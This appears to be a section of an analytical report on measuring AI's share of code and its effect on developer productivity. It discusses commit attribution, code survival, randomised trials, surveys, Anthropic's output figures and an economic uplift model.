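Whether an agent leaves a trace depends on how its maker set it up and whether users change the settings. Claude Code can add a co-author line to its commits, but users can turn this off. OpenAI's Codex leaves its marks mainly on pull requests, and some other agents may not sign commits at all. If an agent writes 40 of 100 commits and signs them all, a search for signatures puts its share at 40%. If users turn the signature off for half of those commits, the search puts it at 20%, although the agent wrote just as much.

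These differences are large enough to make a study miss a major tool. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) identified AI commits from account names, email addresses and co-author lines. Of the 302,579 commits it analysed, 46% came from Claude, 39% from GitHub Copilot, and the rest from Cursor, Devin and Gemini. Codex did not reach the 10,000 commits needed for inclusion. Yet Robbes and colleagues, who also searched pull requests and instruction files, think Codex is probably the second most popular agent in new projects. The samples differ, but part of the gap surely comes from where Codex leaves evidence of its use.

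Searching comments inside the code gives different results again. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and attributed 91.5% of the files they kept to ChatGPT and 7.5% to Copilot. Agents were rare then, which explains some of the difference, but ChatGPT still dominated when Mao and colleagues ran a similar search on code up to the end of 2025. People who paste code from a chatbot sometimes credit it in a comment, and they have no reason to add an agent's co-author line.

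The new projects also contain indirect signs of hidden AI use. Their median AI-assisted commit added 42 lines, somewhat more than in the older projects, but their median supposedly human commit added 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older projects. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people now write so much more by hand, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them. They are probably right to some extent, but new projects might have larger commits even without AI, because developers starting a project write whole files from scratch, while those maintaining an old one mostly make small repairs. Comparing the new projects with projects of the same age from before 2023 would help to separate the two explanations.

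### Code survival

Repositories also show what happens to code after a team merges it. Git, the program that records most projects' history, can list the commit that last changed each line of a file. To measure code survival, researchers check at later dates whether the lines added by a merged change are still there. Renaming a file, moving a function or running a formatter can make unchanged code appear to have been deleted. Because recently merged lines have had less time to disappear, many studies compare the loss rates of AI and human lines of the same age.

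Studies disagree about how long agent code lasts compared with human code. According to *Will It Survive?* (2026), Xia and Miller tracked lines in 182 repositories and found that agent code disappeared at 1.11 times the rate of human code, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent code did need more corrections. Some other studies have found that agent code lasts longer than human code, and others that developers modify it sooner.

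Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much of this disagreement comes from the measurements. They reanalysed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories. For agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference from human code but not its direction. For Devin, which works autonomously, the direction also depended on the method.

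The choice of weighting can have this effect. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 lines in one pull request and 10 lines in each of nine others, and the team later deletes the large one. Then 8% of the lines survive (90 of 1,090), but 90% of the pull requests do. *Will It Survive?* gives every pull request the same weight, so one huge change can't dominate the result.

The results also depend on how long a study follows the code. Mao and colleagues found that after seven days, there was little difference in edits between AI and human code. After 30 and 90 days, the AI code had received more edits from more people, mainly because developers kept returning to a small part of it.

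Survival studies also rely on AI traces, so they count unsigned AI code as human. If 80% of human lines and 60% of AI lines survive, but AI wrote a quarter of the lines counted as human, the measured survival rate for human code is 75%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Mao and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their human code from before each repository's first known AI commit. But that makes the human code older, and if developers now edit all code more often than they used to, AI code would show more follow-up edits for that reason alone.

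Excluding code that didn't last can change AI's share, as it did in the invented feature, where the share fell from 60% to 50%. But even an accurate survival rate would be hard to interpret, because the code that remains isn't necessarily the most useful. A function that nobody calls can survive for years because nobody has a reason to open the file, while developers may rewrite the busiest part of a program every month as users' needs change.

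Flawed code also survives. Liu and colleagues used automatic checkers to find problems that AI commits had introduced, most of which affected maintainability, such as unused variables. Of the 464,900 problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, including 4,893 that were more than nine months old. A survival count would include the lines containing those problems in AI's share, along with lines that work well.

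## What a share of code says about productivity

A team's AI code share does not determine how much its output has grown, because AI can either add to the code that people write or replace it. Suppose AI writes 90% of a team's code. If the developers still write as much by hand as before, their lines are a tenth of the total, so the team now produces ten times as many lines. If AI only types what the developers would otherwise have typed, the team produces no extra lines.

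In the replacement case, the benefit is saved time, and it is smaller than the share suggests. Suppose a developer spent 30% of working time writing code and AI removes 90% of that. The same work then takes 73% of the time, a speedup of 1 / 0.73, or 1.37. Prompting the AI and reviewing its output reduce the speedup. If they take 10% of the original working time, it falls to 1 / 0.83, or 1.20, and if they take 27%, there is no speedup. Even if writing code took no time, the speedup would be only 1.43, because meetings, design and the rest of the job would take as long as before.

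In the expansion case, ten times the lines means ten times the output only if the extra lines are as useful as the old ones. They usually aren't, because a team that has to write everything by hand does the most valuable work first.

### Comparing developers over time

Daniotti and colleagues, whose classifier estimated AI's share of Python functions, also tested whether developers made more commits in the quarters when they used more AI. Their regression compares each developer with the same developer in other quarters and controls for trends that affected everyone. In the preprint, going from no AI to a 30% share was associated with 2.4% more commits per quarter. In the *Science* version, they estimated a 3.6% increase for a 29% share.

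If the 29% of code written by AI had all been added to what developers wrote by hand, the total amount of code would have grown by 41%. Unless commits also became much larger, the 3.6% increase in commits suggests that AI mostly replaced code developers would have written themselves. The share was also a poor guide to which developers gained. Senior developers made 6.2% more commits at a 29% share, while early-career developers, who used AI more, showed no statistically significant increase.

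The 3.6% probably underestimates the association. The preprint estimated a developer's AI share from about eight functions at a time, and the noise in such small samples pushes the estimated effect towards zero. But the association may not be causal. Developers might use more AI in quarters when they are busy with a new project, and according to the preprint, its design is not optimised for identifying causal effects.

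Tabachnyk and colleagues found a larger effect for Transform Code, a feature of Google's editor that changes code according to a written instruction. They compared about 36,000 developers who adopted the feature during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't, subtracting the trend among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Adoption was associated with 17.5% more submitted changes per month (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%).

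However, the active coding time per change did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for the size of the change. If each change took as long as before and developers submitted 17.5% more of them, they must have spent roughly 17.5% more time coding. The feature may have freed that time elsewhere, but adopters' searches for information outside the editor became only 3.6% shorter, which seems too little to account for it. Or developers may have started using the feature when they moved from planning a project to coding it, and would have submitted more changes anyway. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for the phase of work. The effect was largest in the first two months, which they attribute to the novelty of the tool, but a move from planning to coding could also explain it.

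### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids the problem of timing, because chance decides when a developer uses AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes two such trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025, but the gap between belief and measurement is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of developers' own estimates.

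The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. This kind of selection can hide a large effect. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, and the developer submits only the others, the trial will show no speedup.

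METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the trial's estimates, but can't tell from the trial how much larger.

### What developers report

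DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the average self-reported share of code written by AI rose from 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51.9% in the second, when the survey covered more than 400 companies. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers hand to AI, because respondents probably didn't count lines.

The median pull request at these companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, a factor of 1.6, which DX calls nearly a doubling. DX thinks this happened because AI writes more lines than people do. If so, part of the rise in AI's share comes from wordier code. Longer pull requests also take longer to review. DX does not give the number of pull requests, so its survey doesn't show whether the companies produced more software.

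METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers for the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might spend four days of the week on core work without AI and one day building dashboards with an agent. If the dashboards would have taken 20 days by hand, the researcher has done 24 days' work in five, a speedup of 4.8. But if the dashboards are only as valuable as one day of core work, the researcher has produced no more value than in five days of core work without AI.

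Even the value estimates may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample was also far from random, with a response rate of about 2% among people METR emailed.

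### Anthropic's code per engineer

Anthropic's published figures on code output and AI code share indicate that AI is mostly adding code there rather than replacing code people would have written. The company reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code as of May. The other 20% would be about 1.6 times the total daily output in 2024, although people did not type all of it.

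Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The figure may also not describe most engineers, because it seems to be a mean, although the company refers to the "typical engineer". If nine out of ten engineers doubled their output and the other produced 62 times as much as before, the mean would be eight.

In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 staff from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should have excluded work such as optional dashboards. METR suspects people who answer Anthropic's surveys include such work anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than the poll result.

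Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a much larger output figure. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a Chinese news summary of the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

The 8-fold and 45-fold figures both compare daily code per engineer with 2024, but they may use different definitions. The 8-fold figure is based on merged lines, while the news summary of the 45-fold figure gives no unit and does not explain who counts as an engineer. If the definitions match, output per engineer grew by a factor of 5.6 in one quarter, compared with 1.4 in the quarter before. Engineers running many agents at once might achieve that, but a broader definition of contributed code would also raise the figure.

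The AI share gives another reason for caution. Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September. If the rest was close to 10%, and the 45-fold increase applies to the same code, the code not credited to Claude was, per engineer, about 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand. Claude's share may have been far above 90% (at 98%, the remainder falls to 0.9 times the 2024 output), much of the remainder may have been auto-generated, or the two numbers may count different code.

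### From lines of code to uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing, given an eightfold increase in code. He estimated uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output. Kwa's conclusions are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

The simplest version uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

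research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the fraction of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, then

uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. If coding took 30% of researchers' time (β = 0.3), uplift would be 1.87, and if it took 70%, uplift would be 4.29.

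Kwa also tested how the answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. When σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other things. At σ = 0.5, code output can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding about 23 times as fast. When σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about five times is enough. Both cases lead to nearly the same uplift, as the middle column of the table shows. The right-hand column shows the results of applying Kwa's equations to the later figure of 45.

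| σ | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The values in the middle column agree only because M happens to be eight there. σ has little effect on the result when M is close to e², or 7.39, but it matters again when M is 45. So even if the figure of 45 is based on merged lines counted in the same way, the model can't convert it into a precise uplift.

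These calculations treat every line as equally useful. In a more realistic version, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumes that AI speeds up the high-stakes part much less. For example, if half of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI, AI would speed up writing that code by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes code by a factor of 2.8. Uplift would then be 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the mixes of code Kwa finds plausible.

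AI may also write more lines for the same functionality. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this estimate comes from ten developers and could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

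Two other problems are harder to quantify. Researchers may be producing a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that draws a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. The model partly allows for this, but it assumes that people divide their time in the way that most advances research. They might spend too much time coding because working with agents is fun or their employer encourages it.

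After weighing all this, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, one of the METR staff who disagree, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in the simple model. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the original uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22.

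An uplift of 2.5 per researcher would speed up AI progress by a factor of less than 2.5, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow when researchers write code faster. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researcher speed raised to the power 0.55 times computing power raised to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.66, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress.

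### Counting tasks instead of code

Counting finished tasks avoids the distortion caused by wordy code. Anthropic has Claude judge whether each session with its coding agent clearly succeeded without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

A success rate relates fairly directly to time saved. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and a developer needs 20 minutes to brief the agent and check the result. If the developer redoes every failed task by hand, the average task takes 109 minutes at a success rate of 26% and 49 minutes at 76%, so the speedup rises from 1.1 times to 2.5 times.

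Anthropic's measure does not include the time people spend briefing Claude and checking its work, and it covers only the tasks people choose to give Claude. If engineers respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks, the success rate can fall while the model does more of the work. Anthropic also uses Claude to grade its own product, and Claude may accept a result that an engineer later has to fix.

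Other researchers estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this for seven of its technical staff, using records of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on tasks where they used the agent, which METR calls a soft upper bound on their true productivity gain. Epoch AI, a research group, has used language models to make similar estimates. It says the main reason to treat them as upper bounds is that engineers without AI would have built less, or something different, instead of writing the same code by hand.

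In an extreme example from Anthropic's essay, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on them, so it didn't save four years of work.
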